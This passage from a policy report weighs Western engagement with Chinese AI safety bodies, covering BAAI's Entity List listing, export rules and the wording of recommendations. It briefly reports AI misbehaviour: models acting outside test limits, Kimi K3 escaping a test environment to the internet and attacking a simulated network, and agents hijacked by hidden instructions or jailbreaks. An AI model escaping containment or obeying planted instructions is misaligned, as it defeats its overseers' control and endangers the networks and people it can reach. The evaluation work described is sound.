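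Some Chinese officials may insist that everything go through the network. A sensible reply would be to ask who in CnAISDA can approve a project, answer technical questions and keep a document within a small group. If nobody can, contact with the network should be limited to dialogue.

### A comparison

The last column below shows the highest step on the ladder of contact that public evidence could support for each institution. This upper limit applies to a careful project on the stated topic and assumes that the law allows the exchange. No institution reaches the top step, sharing sensitive findings, because an outsider could not check where the findings went afterwards.

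| Institution | Suitable topic | Main hazard | Deepest form the evidence could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Tests for misuse of coding models | Serves a ministry that promotes the companies it tests | Exchange of published test methods |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Tests for severe risks | Develops advanced models; works with police and SenseTime on standards | Joint testing of downloadable models with public questions |
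| TC260 | AI agents; definitions of incidents | Writes content-control standards under the CAC's guidance | Joint standards work on published drafts |
| TC28/SC42 | General management of AI risk | Also works on facial recognition | Joint standards work through ISO and IEC |
| Tsinghua's I-AIIG | Definitions, thresholds and policy | Outsiders may mistake its views for the government's | Regular expert dialogue |
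| BAAI | International scientific discussion | Develops advanced models; US export restrictions | Regular expert dialogue; more for some governments, as in Singapore |
| Peng Cheng Lab | Its director's views on loss of control | Cyberattack training and military ties | Attending the same conference |
| CAC | What would make it stop a release | Censorship | Dialogue between governments, with no technical help |
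| Beijing-AISI | Tests for loss of control and AI agents | Depends on one person; uncertain influence | Exchange of published test methods |
| Shanghai AI Safety Governance Laboratory | Local certification of AI products | Support from the local branch of the CAC | Attending a conference |
| CnAISDA | Introductions and mutual recognition of tests | No visible staff; documents may reach CCID | Regular expert dialogue |
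| Concordia AI | Introductions, translation and public tests | Foreigners' reliance on one interpreter; pressure on its staff | Joint testing of downloadable models with public questions |

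## Why a promising partner is not an endorsed one

The last column of that comparison lists upper limits on contact with each institution, not recommendations. Elmgren and Guest gave a similar warning when they named the five most promising counterparts in October 2024. They did not necessarily endorse all forms of engagement, since some might do more harm than good, and they said that calling an institution relatively promising was not "blanket approval" of cooperation with it.

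The warning follows from their question, which was where an outside body should look if it wanted to engage. They could answer it by identifying the most promising partner, without judging whether any partner was worth engaging.

### What "promising" can mean

Readers of a shortlist tend to run four claims together.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | CAICT is a better partner than the CAC | A comparison of the two |
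| A is good enough | Working with CAICT is better than not working with it | An estimate of the benefits and harms, set against the best alternative |
| A is good enough for this topic and form | CAICT is worth meeting to compare published tests of coding models | The same estimate for one project |
| A will stay good enough | CAICT will still be suitable when the project ends | A forecast of its work, its ties and the law |

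A ranking is the easiest of these to defend because it can leave out the dangers that all the candidates share. Every Chinese institution is subject to the same intelligence law and military-civil fusion policy. Those dangers largely cancel out in a comparison of CAICT with Shanghai AI Lab, but they count in full in deciding whether to work with either.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the claims can differ. A foreign institute is considering three Chinese laboratories as partners for either a seminar or a joint test of an AI model. Each score is the benefit minus the harm, and zero is the value of the best thing the institute could do without any of the laboratories.

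| Laboratory | Seminar | Joint test |
|---|---|---|
| North | 3 − 1 = 2 | 7 − 10 = −3 |
| East | 2 − 1 = 1 | 6 − 11 = −5 |
| South | 4 − 1 = 3 | 2 − 9 = −7 |

North is the best of the three for a joint test, but the institute should turn it down, because the test would leave the institute three points worse off than working alone. North is still worth inviting to a seminar. The ranking also depends on the form of contact, since South is the best choice for a seminar and the worst for a joint test.

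Suppose the institute finds that it has overestimated the harm of every joint test by four points. The order of the laboratories stays the same, but the test with North now has a net benefit of one point, so the institute should go ahead. The institute could therefore be confident about which laboratory is best without knowing whether to work with it.

Time can be put into the same terms. Suppose setting up a two-year project subtracts three points and finishing it adds five, but the project adds nothing if the Chinese partner becomes unavailable first. If the chance of losing the partner is 10 percent, the project is worth 1.5 points on average (0.9 × 5 − 3). At 40 percent it breaks even, and at 50 percent it loses half a point. A project that produces something useful every few months is less exposed to this risk, because the partners keep what they have already gained if it ends early.

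### BAAI joins the Entity List

BAAI, one of the five institutions on Elmgren and Guest's list, became much harder to work with less than six months after they published it. On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department added 80 organisations, including BAAI, from China and several other countries to the Entity List. In *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security accused a group of 12 of them, including BAAI, of developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for users close to China's "military-industrial complex".

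The bureau's rule, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), is a little more specific. It gives the same explanation for listing BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology: they had acquired or tried to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes". The rule does not specify which of the two did what. It lists an address for the company on the same floor of the same building as one of BAAI's addresses, which suggests a connection between them but is not evidence of military work.

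The bureau published no evidence with the rule. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which organisations go on the list. It needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation is acting against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This is a far lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require. A majority can add an organisation, but only a unanimous vote can remove one, so a single department can keep BAAI on the list.

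BAAI said it was shocked by the listing. Its statement called it a "wrong decision without any factual basis", according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). Chen reports in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI* that BAAI described itself as non-governmental and non-profit and demanded that Washington revoke the decision. Cheng (2025) writes in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* that BAAI also pointed to its part in international dialogues on AI safety and to the roughly 200 models it had released for anyone to use.

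The label "non-governmental" is hard to reconcile with BAAI's funding from the Beijing city government and the science ministry. The safety dialogues took place, but they don't answer the accusation, since an institute can host foreign scientists and also work for the army. The open models are a slightly better defence. Anyone can download them, so military use alone would not prove that BAAI made them for the military. But the accusation concerns the purpose of BAAI's work, and neither side has published anything that would settle what that purpose is.

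### What the listing restricts

The bureau will normally refuse a licence to send BAAI anything covered by US export rules, which apply to software and technical know-how as well as chips. The restriction also covers some products made outside the United States, so a European or Singaporean institute may need to check what its equipment and software contain. Giving controlled source code to a BAAI employee can count as an export even if the employee is in the United States at the time.

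The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) says that American companies may still deal with a listed organisation, but it calls any such transaction a "Red Flag" and advises caution. The export rules do not forbid buying from the organisation or sending it money for a lawful purpose. An American can also attend BAAI's conference, argue with its researchers or cite their papers, as long as no controlled technology changes hands.

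Joint research may be legal too. Information resulting from "fundamental research" is outside the export rules if the researchers are free to publish their results and methods. The bureau explains this in an answer about universities, but the exemption depends on the kind of research, not the kind of partner. Data used in a project can still need a licence even if the results do not.

This is awkward for AI safety work. Two teams that write a set of test questions and publish it may need no licence, but if they keep the questions secret, the project may no longer count as fundamental research and so may need one. A cautious institute working with BAAI would draw roughly the same line between open work and secret tests anyway.

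Standards work has its own exemption. In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed export controls from certain technology and software released while developing standards, even if listed organisations take part, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS amends EAR to expand standards related activity exemptions* (2024). The bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Major Update to U.S. Leadership in Global Standards* (2024) presents the change as a way to keep American companies active in international standards. An American engineer could therefore probably stay in an IEEE working group with BAAI staff, but should check that the material discussed qualifies.

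The rules for **subsidiaries** can change quickly. The listing covers BAAI's branches but not separate companies that it owns. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that would extend every listing to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. It then suspended the rule for a year, as Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. After that date, an exchange with a company that BAAI owns could need a licence that it did not need before.

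### Caution beyond the law

A listing can discourage activities it doesn't forbid, partly because the United States keeps several lists and people confuse them. The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals is much stricter than the Entity List. Americans may not provide services to anyone on the Treasury's list, including reviewing and publishing their scientific papers.

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, got this wrong in March 2026, when its handbook linked to a government search tool that covered far more organisations than the Treasury's list. Baptista reported for Reuters that the new policy would have banned papers from researchers at any organisation under American sanctions. The organisers reversed the policy after China's largest federation of technology professionals called a boycott. In an apology on the conference website (*The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information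 Processing Systems*, 2026), they blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. The corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only people and institutions on the Treasury's list or affiliated with someone on it.

The mistake had effects beyond the four days it lasted. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that Chinese professional bodies withdrew funding from scientists who wanted to attend, and that some Chinese scientists refused to help oversee the reviews. BAAI had no special part in this episode, but the episode suggests that a university lawyer who sees BAAI's name on a government list may forbid a conversation that the law allows.

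BAAI has still kept some prominent foreign contacts. Two American winners of the Turing Award spoke at the opening of its June 2026 conference, according to *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (2026), from the state website China.org.cn. Whitfield Diffie, a founder of modern cryptography, spoke about AI and security and then talked with a BAAI security researcher. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, spoke by video.

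When Commerce listed BAAI, The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) warned that the decision would make it harder for countries to work together on AI risks. The conference is weak evidence against that prediction, because famous scientists late in their careers can accept an invitation that a young researcher on a federal grant would refuse, and a speech is much less sensitive than a joint test. There is also no published list of the people who declined to come.

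There is no sign that Commerce has taken BAAI off the list. To be removed, BAAI would have to send the committee a written request with supporting documents. Protesting in the press does not start the process. BAAI would remain under the restrictions until the bureau published the removal.

### Was the recommendation wrong?

BAAI did some work in all three of an AISI's core functions, but Elmgren and Guest's 2024 study recommended it only for international cooperation, citing its conferences and its role in IDAIS. American law still allows conferences and dialogue with BAAI, but a reader who took the recommendation as clearance to share software would have had to stop.

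The advice has still lost some of its value, because a BAAI conference is a less useful place for the two governments to meet than it was in 2024. The listing does not forbid attendance, but an American official can hardly appear at an event whose host the US government accuses of helping the Chinese army.

The study may also have missed something. The rule describes models and chips that the two organisations had already developed by March 2025, so if Commerce's accusation is true, at least some of that work had probably begun before October 2024. Elmgren and Guest's entry on BAAI does not mention it. They searched for AI safety work, which was unlikely to turn up a defence contract. They knew about Peng Cheng Lab's military links because another researcher had already studied Chinese cyber ranges. An entry that mentioned no military link was therefore never good evidence that the institution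 had none.

If Commerce is wrong, the study missed nothing, but the restrictions still apply. Sending software to BAAI has therefore become legally risky, whoever is right. The listing is a good reason to distrust the study on military ties, but it doesn't justify rejecting the study's advice to talk to BAAI.

The lack of an update about the listing is easier to criticise. In August 2025, five months after the listing, the web page for *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* gained a note about CnAISDA. The note did not mention that BAAI, one of the five recommended institutions, was now on the Entity List, and BAAI remained in the table of the most promising counterparts.

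### Objections to the caveat

A published shortlist may work as an endorsement even if it comes with a disclaimer. In the 2024 study, the table of five institutions is on the first page and has a column headed "Recommended topics", but the remark about blanket approval is on page 12. The web page reproduces the table without that remark. A busy official will remember the five names, and a Chinese institution that wants to publicise its place on the list has no reason to quote the caveat.

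Elmgren and Guest could reply that the sentence introducing the table is conditional, because it recommends the five "to the extent that" outsiders want to engage. But this condition is easy to overlook, and it doesn't specify the form of contact. The objection is right about how people read, but that is a reason to put the limits in the table, not to abolish the list. If the BAAI row had read "conferences and dialogue only", anyone copying the row would have copied the limit too.

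**A disclaimer can also shift responsibility to the reader.** If a joint project goes badly, whoever wrote the list can say they never approved the project. This is partly fair, because only the laboratory can judge what it plans to share, which country's law applies to it and what else it could do with its time. Elmgren and Guest could not know these things about a particular laboratory.

They were responsible, however, for what they had investigated and for telling readers where they had not looked. Not knowing a reader's project is a good reason to leave the final decision to that reader. But if they had not searched for military contracts, they needed to say so, because a general remark about downsides does not convey it.

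"Not blanket approval" is also too vague, since it could mean approving nearly every kind of cooperation or hardly any. Elmgren and Guest did not say which forms of contact with their recommended institutions they would advise against, so almost no later event could show that they were wrong. They were more definite about the drawbacks of Peng Cheng Lab and the CAC, and could have been as clear about the five institutions they recommended.

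Ending the ranking of Chinese institutions would not stop outsiders from choosing partners, and many would choose the most famous. In 2024 that could easily have been BAAI, because of its conference. A foreign institute that wanted to compare safety tests might have gone there first, whereas by following the study it would have gone to CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab. Fame is a particularly bad guide to hazards. Someone who knows Gao Wen for his writing on AI risk could still be unaware of Peng Cheng Lab's work with a military university.

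A list can also make the five institutions it names look more important by attracting visitors to them, while newer institutions get less attention. A reader who still relies on the 2024 table, for example, would miss Beijing-AISI and its newer tests for loss of control. This is a reason to date and update a ranking rather than abandon it, because a reader with no ranking would probably not have heard of Beijing-AISI either.

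### How to word a recommendation

A useful recommendation names the topic, the form of contact, the date and the events that should make readers reconsider it. It should also tell them what nobody checked. An entry for BAAI could have looked like this invented example:

> As of October 2024, we recommend BAAI for public conferences and unofficial dialogue on severe AI risks. We have not assessed it for joint testing or for sharing unpublished methods, and we did not search for military contracts. This entry expires in October 2025. It should be reconsidered sooner if a government restricts dealings with BAAI, if evidence of defence work appears, or if BAAI stops holding its safety forum.

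The entry is only about 60 words long, and it would have worked as intended on 25 March 2025, because a reader who heard about the listing would have known it mattered even if nobody had updated the web page. Research groups often lose the money or staff to maintain a list, so the expiry date is also useful because it ends a recommendation without anyone having to withdraw it.

In the example, a listing is a reason to reconsider the recommendation, but it does not trigger automatic withdrawal. Automatic withdrawal would let the US Commerce Department decide whom a Singaporean institute may talk to, on evidence that neither the institute nor BAAI has seen. The institute might instead look into the accusation and stop sharing software, but continue to attend the conference. Automatic withdrawal makes sense for some other events. If a partner passes on a confidential document without permission,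 for example, the outsider should stop sharing documents before investigating.

A recommendation can also state what the partner is being compared with, since even a table has room for "better than the other Chinese institutions we studied" or "better than running the test without a partner." Elmgren and Guest had evidence for the first claim, but a director needs evidence for the second before approving a joint test.

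## What different outsiders can do, and on what terms

A joint test that would be reckless for one outsider may be reasonable for another, because they hold different secrets and answer to different people. A university that works only with published methods cannot leak a government's test questions, but it also cannot tell a Chinese ministry what the university's own government would accept.

| Outsider | What it can offer | What it could lose |
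|---|---|---|
| US institute | Experience of testing unreleased models; a route to the US government | Companies' trust, secret test questions, support in Congress |
| UK institute | Testing software and a large technical team | Access to American models; its close work with the US institute |
| Other governments | A meeting place that both powers accept; in the EU's case, a large market | Good relations with Washington or Beijing |
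| AI companies | Knowledge of how advanced models fail in use | Trade secrets; their own government's trust |
| Universities | Open research and freedom to criticise | Grants, academic freedom, the safety of staff |
| Non-profits and funders | Introductions, money and speed | Access to officials; a reputation for independence |

### The American and British institutes

CAISSI would be a valuable partner for a Chinese institute, but an unlikely one. American companies let it test their models before release, and they would be less willing to do so if they thought the results might reach a Chinese competitor. Its official tasks also make partnership less likely. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among them assessing "adversary" AI systems and working to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. CAISSI is also part of the Commerce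 Department, which runs the Entity List.

CAISSI could still talk to Chinese institutes, for example by supplying experts for the incident channel that the Associated Press reported in September. But a Chinese institute would have trouble knowing who at CAISSI could keep a promise. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, complained to the commerce secretary that one head of CAISSI had lasted four days in April and that the next had resigned after three months. In practice, CAISSI has tested Chinese models without Chinese partners, starting with DeepSeek's in September 2025.

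The British institute has more freedom. It met Beijing-AISI in October 2024, and British delegates attended CnAISDA's workshop in July 2026. No British law forbids such meetings, although export controls cover some technical know-how and the Official Secrets Acts protect what staff learn from intelligence agencies. In practice, the institute depends on American companies for access to the most advanced models, which limits what it can do. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the British institute tested the model with its American counterpart, not with a Chinese one. A published tool or a workshop is unlikely to endanger that relationship, but a joint test with a Chinese laboratory might.

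### Governments between the two

Singapore is useful mainly because Americans and Chinese are both willing to meet there. In April 2025 it hosted the conference that led to the first Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, to which Chinese and American scientists contributed. Researchers from Shanghai AI Lab contributed to the 2026 edition. This kind of engagement exposes very little sensitive information, because it produces a public document about what to study.

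A country in this position has to worry about both powers. The American letter telling countries to choose a side was still a draft in August 2026. Stanciuc reports that it was meant to end the overlap between WAICO's 38 members and the 25 signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led grouping. American export rules can also apply to American software used in a Singaporean laboratory.

EU members have the same problem but more leverage. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office demand technical documents from any company, including a Chinese company, that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. So a European official who wants to know how a Chinese developer tested its model may do better to ask the developer under the Act than to ask a state laboratory for a favour. Each member can also make its own contacts with Chinese institutions. The Netherlands sent delegates to CnAISDA's workshop, where they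 could hear about Chinese test methods without committing their country to a project.

### AI companies

The clearest recent refusal came from Anthropic. At a closed meeting in Singapore in 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic staff for access to the company's Mythos model, and Anthropic said no. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report, adds that the request alarmed the White House's National Security Council. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, but this was their inference.

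The refusal was an easy decision because Anthropic was keeping Mythos from the general public and, since September 2025, has barred companies that are more than half Chinese-owned from using its models. Other American companies also face limits on what they can share, from export rules and secrecy agreements.

The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot that acted outside the limits of their tests that summer. Engineers might find it useful to compare how a model got past those limits and which alarm went off first. These comparisons would do little to make anyone's model more capable. But a company would be in serious trouble if it described an accident to a Chinese state laboratory before telling its own government. Publishing an incident report is safer and also reaches Moonshot.

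### Universities, non-profits and funders

Universities can usually discuss their methods more freely than companies, but they have less protection when a partnership becomes a political issue. In January 2025 the University of Michigan ended a joint engineering institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong University after the chair of the House select committee on China raised security concerns. The institute was not an AI safety project, but the case shows that an American university may give up a long partnership under pressure before a law requires it.

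Pressure can also come from China. In early 2025 Sheffield Hallam University in England told a professor to stop researching forced labour in China, after Chinese officials had pressured its staff there. The university apologised in October and let the work resume. A university that earns a lot from Chinese students should therefore ask whether it could risk publishing a result that embarrassed its partner.

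Non-profits can arrange meetings that governments would find awkward. The Carnegie Endowment, for example, hosted the Singapore meeting at which the think tank asked for Mythos. But a host cannot stop participants from making inappropriate requests, and may have to explain them to officials at home. Since 2017, Chinese law has also required foreign non-profits to register with the police, or to find a Chinese partner for temporary activities.

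Funders can make it easier for grantees to refuse some work. If a grant agreement rules out work on content filters, a small non-profit can tell its Chinese partner that the funder won't allow it, without accusing anyone. A funder can also pay for work that needs no partner, such as translating Chinese standards or testing Chinese models.

### The international network, without China

Institutes from ten jurisdictions founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists the jurisdictions as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

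DigiChina thought that China was absent at least partly because it had no institute. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Kenya and Australia were invited even though, as Elmgren and Guest pointed out, neither had an institute and Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement from which the network grew. CnAISDA appeared less than three months later and described itself as China's representative in dialogue with such institutes, but China still did not get a seat.

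In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the group's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain coordinates, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The group met again in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members, so no Chinese body had joined by then.

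There is also no public sign that a Chinese body has taken part in the network's joint tests. A 2025 exercise checked models' safeguards in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, but the network's members ran it.

Chinese testers can still use some of the results. The network's first guidance document, which it completed for the Seoul meeting, is public. It has advice for outside evaluators on how to choose a benchmark, keep scores comparable and bring out a model's full ability. Joint work on that last subject could help a rival, but the members still published general advice about it, presumably while keeping their best techniques private.

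### Member, observer or neither

*Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024), published in a Chinese state newspaper, argues that China should be a full member because the network is trying to agree on how to test advanced AI, and Chinese companies make a lot of it. Membership might also let a Chinese developer use a single test report in Singapore and Paris, if members accepted one another's results. Graylin and colleagues report that several people at the 2026 Shanghai conference, without prompting, supported an international standard for safety testing modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

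Before the network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed three tiers of membership. Core members would vote and have access to everything the network shared, and would need strong cybersecurity in return. If a Chinese institution joined this tier, the Americans and British would probably stop sharing anything sensitive through the network. China would then gain little from joining, and the other eight members would lose access to that information.

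It is also unclear who would take the seat, because CnAISDA began as a loose network without a secretariat, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*.

Adan and colleagues suggested admitting particular Chinese actors in a lower tier, as associates or observers. These could be prominent scientists, university centres or technical research organisations. Observers would join working groups on specific projects and see only selected material, and a group with a fixed end date could test the arrangement. One objection is that even observers would gain some prestige without having to change anything. Another is that the Chinese government, which may have stayed away to avoid embarrassment, might not accept a lower status.

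Protecting secrets doesn't require excluding China altogether, though exclusion is simpler and probably suits the current American government. Adan and colleagues thought that members might share methods for testing national security risks only with countries that already exchange intelligence with them, which would leave out some existing members too. The network therefore needs an inner group for secrets whether or not China joins, and can be more open about the rest.

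The best of the three options seems to be giving one technical institution observer status on one project whose results the members intend to publish. For example, Shanghai AI Lab could join a group on how to score tests of AI agents as an observer. If the United States objected, the other members could still invite individual Chinese researchers to attend open workshops, as happened in San Francisco. Graylin and colleagues make a similar case for foreign observers at WAICO, arguing that ignoring it would leave AI training in poorer countries to Beijing.

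### Testing Chinese models directly

Outsiders can often find out what a Chinese model can do without a Chinese partner. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the American institute compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the tests covered hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than the leading American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

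Repeated tests also show how fast Chinese developers are catching up. In April 2026 the American institute put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). In July CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December. A Chinese partner might have been less willing to publish such comparisons.

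The British and American test of Kimi K3 was more limited. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, a week after the model came out and before Moonshot's target date for releasing its trained parameters. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They also let it attack a simulated company network, where it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

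That let outsiders warn defenders that Kimi K3 could break into a small, poorly protected network, but they could not tell why the safeguards had failed, whether Moonshot had known, or what its next model would do. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company has not released, and once the trained parameters are public, nobody can recall them.

Direct testing has a few other weaknesses:

- The testers need secure computers. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from another organisation's test environment and reached the open internet, according to Khanna's letter.
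- Politics can affect what a government institute publishes. The announcement of the DeepSeek results quoted the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates", which gives Chinese engineers an excuse to ignore the findings. Khanna also cites reports that the institute has stopped publishing its results on censorship in Chinese models.
- China may restrict access. Graylin and colleagues note press reports from July 2026 that Beijing was considering export limits on its most advanced models, although Chinese laboratories said they felt no pressure to close theirs.

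A partner could help with some of this, especially explaining a failure. But an outsider should run its own test first, so that it knows which questions are worth asking and can more easily tell if the answers are wrong.

### Publishing methods for anyone to use

Safety methods can also reach China without a partnership. AI Frontiers reports that Shanghai AI Lab used Britain's Inspect software in its own tests for severe risks. Britain did not have to negotiate, and anyone who knows Inspect can follow that part of the work more easily.

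Company practices may spread in the same way. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the parameters of its new model, GLM-5.3, for about two weeks to finish security checks and strengthen its safeguards. It offered early access to selected partners and planned to restrict the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Baptista and Chen noticed that Z.ai's wording resembled Anthropic's for the limited release of Mythos. One observer told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. Z.ai may have had other motives, such as pleasing regulators or customers, so the similar wording is only suggestive evidence of influence.

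Even with goodwill on all sides, what testers can safely publish is limited because criminals can read it too. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which testers explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous data, such as questions about weapons or the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards. This works well for sharing methods, but the publisher usually has to talk to Chinese testers to find out whether they have understood a method, changed it or used it only for publicity.

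### Terms for a joint project

If an outsider still sees a reason to work with a Chinese institution, a written agreement can reduce the harm.

| Term | What to write down | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The question, the expected product and who will own it | Someone keeps asking for one more topic |
| Excluded topics | Named subjects, such as political content, weapons knowledge and unpublished ways to improve a model's performance | An expert says too much over dinner |
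| Information and staff | Who receives each file, and which buildings and computers visitors may use | The partner copies a file after receiving it |
| Publication | Both sides may publish all the work, in both languages, without asking permission | The partner quotes only the flattering parts |
| Trial | A few weeks of work that would be useful even if the project ended there | The partner behaves well only during the trial |
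| Review | A date on which the project ends unless both sides renew it | The reviewers have become attached to the project |
| Stopping | Events that suspend sharing at once, and who makes the decision | The partner keeps what it already has |

A foreign university would have little chance of enforcing these terms against a Chinese ministry in court. It should therefore share only what it could tolerate losing if the ministry broke them all. The terms are still useful because a breach gives the university a clear reason to stop, and because its own staff need to know the limits.

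Open publication is probably the most protective term of a collaboration. People who expect to publish all their work have to decide at the start what to leave out of the project. Open publication also makes the project easier to defend, since a suspicious legislator can read the results.

### A university receives a request

Suppose a Chinese ministry's testing centre asks a professor at a Dutch university to co-write a standard for testing AI agents. The centre offers €400,000 over two years and would send two researchers, who would need accounts on the university's computing cluster. It also proposes a secret bank of 5,000 test questions, a chapter on "content security" and a signing ceremony in Shanghai.

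The professor is keen, because Chinese developers might use the standard and few people in Europe know how those developers' AI agents fail. The university first asks what the document will become, because if it is to be a Chinese national standard, a committee in Beijing could rewrite it after the Dutch have finished and keep their names on it.

The university also asks whether the centre would pass the questions to anyone else. This concern is realistic, since *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities have begun building a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (facts a model invents). The centre replies that it hopes the document will become a national standard, and that the ministry may use the questions.

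Next, the research security office checks the centre under all its names. Suppose it finds no military work or legal restrictions, but confirms that the ministry also promotes Chinese AI companies. The university can proceed, as long as it remembers that the centre has a reason to prefer easy tests.

The professor then has to say what the joint project would add. On its own, the group could write a standard or comment on Chinese drafts. Working with the centre would add explanations from people who test Chinese agents every day, and a better chance that developers adopt the result. Neither benefit requires the money, the cluster accounts, the secret questions or the ceremony, so the university removes all of them. It also removes the chapter on content security, because that chapter could help with censorship.

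The university offers a three-month trial instead, with each side paying its own costs. The two teams write 20 harmless tasks. In one, an agent tidying a folder finds the password to another folder that it has no permission to open, and the teams check whether it uses the password. They run each task five times on each of two models that anyone can download, and each team separately scores all 200 runs.

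The centre accepts but asks to put content security in an annex. The university answers that the centre may publish whatever it likes as a separate document, without the university's name. After a month of silence, the centre agrees.

The Chinese team scores 184 of the 200 runs (92 percent) as safe, and the Dutch team scores 142 (71 percent). When they compare notes, they find that the agent refused to start the task in the 42 runs they scored differently. The Chinese team counts a refusal as safe because the agent did no damage. The Dutch team does not, because a refusal gives no evidence of how the agent would behave while doing the task. They agree to report refusals separately, which improves both teams' methods and reveals nothing sensitive.

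A university committee now decides, and the professor has no vote. It declines to co-write a national standard because the university could not control later changes to the text. It approves one more year of work on the tasks and scoring rules, which both sides will publish in English and Chinese. The centre may submit the tasks and rules to a Chinese committee under its own name.

The project will end after that year unless both sides renew it. The university will suspend it at once if a government restricts dealings with the centre, evidence of military work appears, or the centre changes the published text without agreement. Staff and students can decline to take part without giving a reason, which matters most to those with family in China.

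If the centre had refused open publication, the committee should have turned down the whole project. The Dutch group could then have written its own tasks and published them for anyone to use, including the centre.
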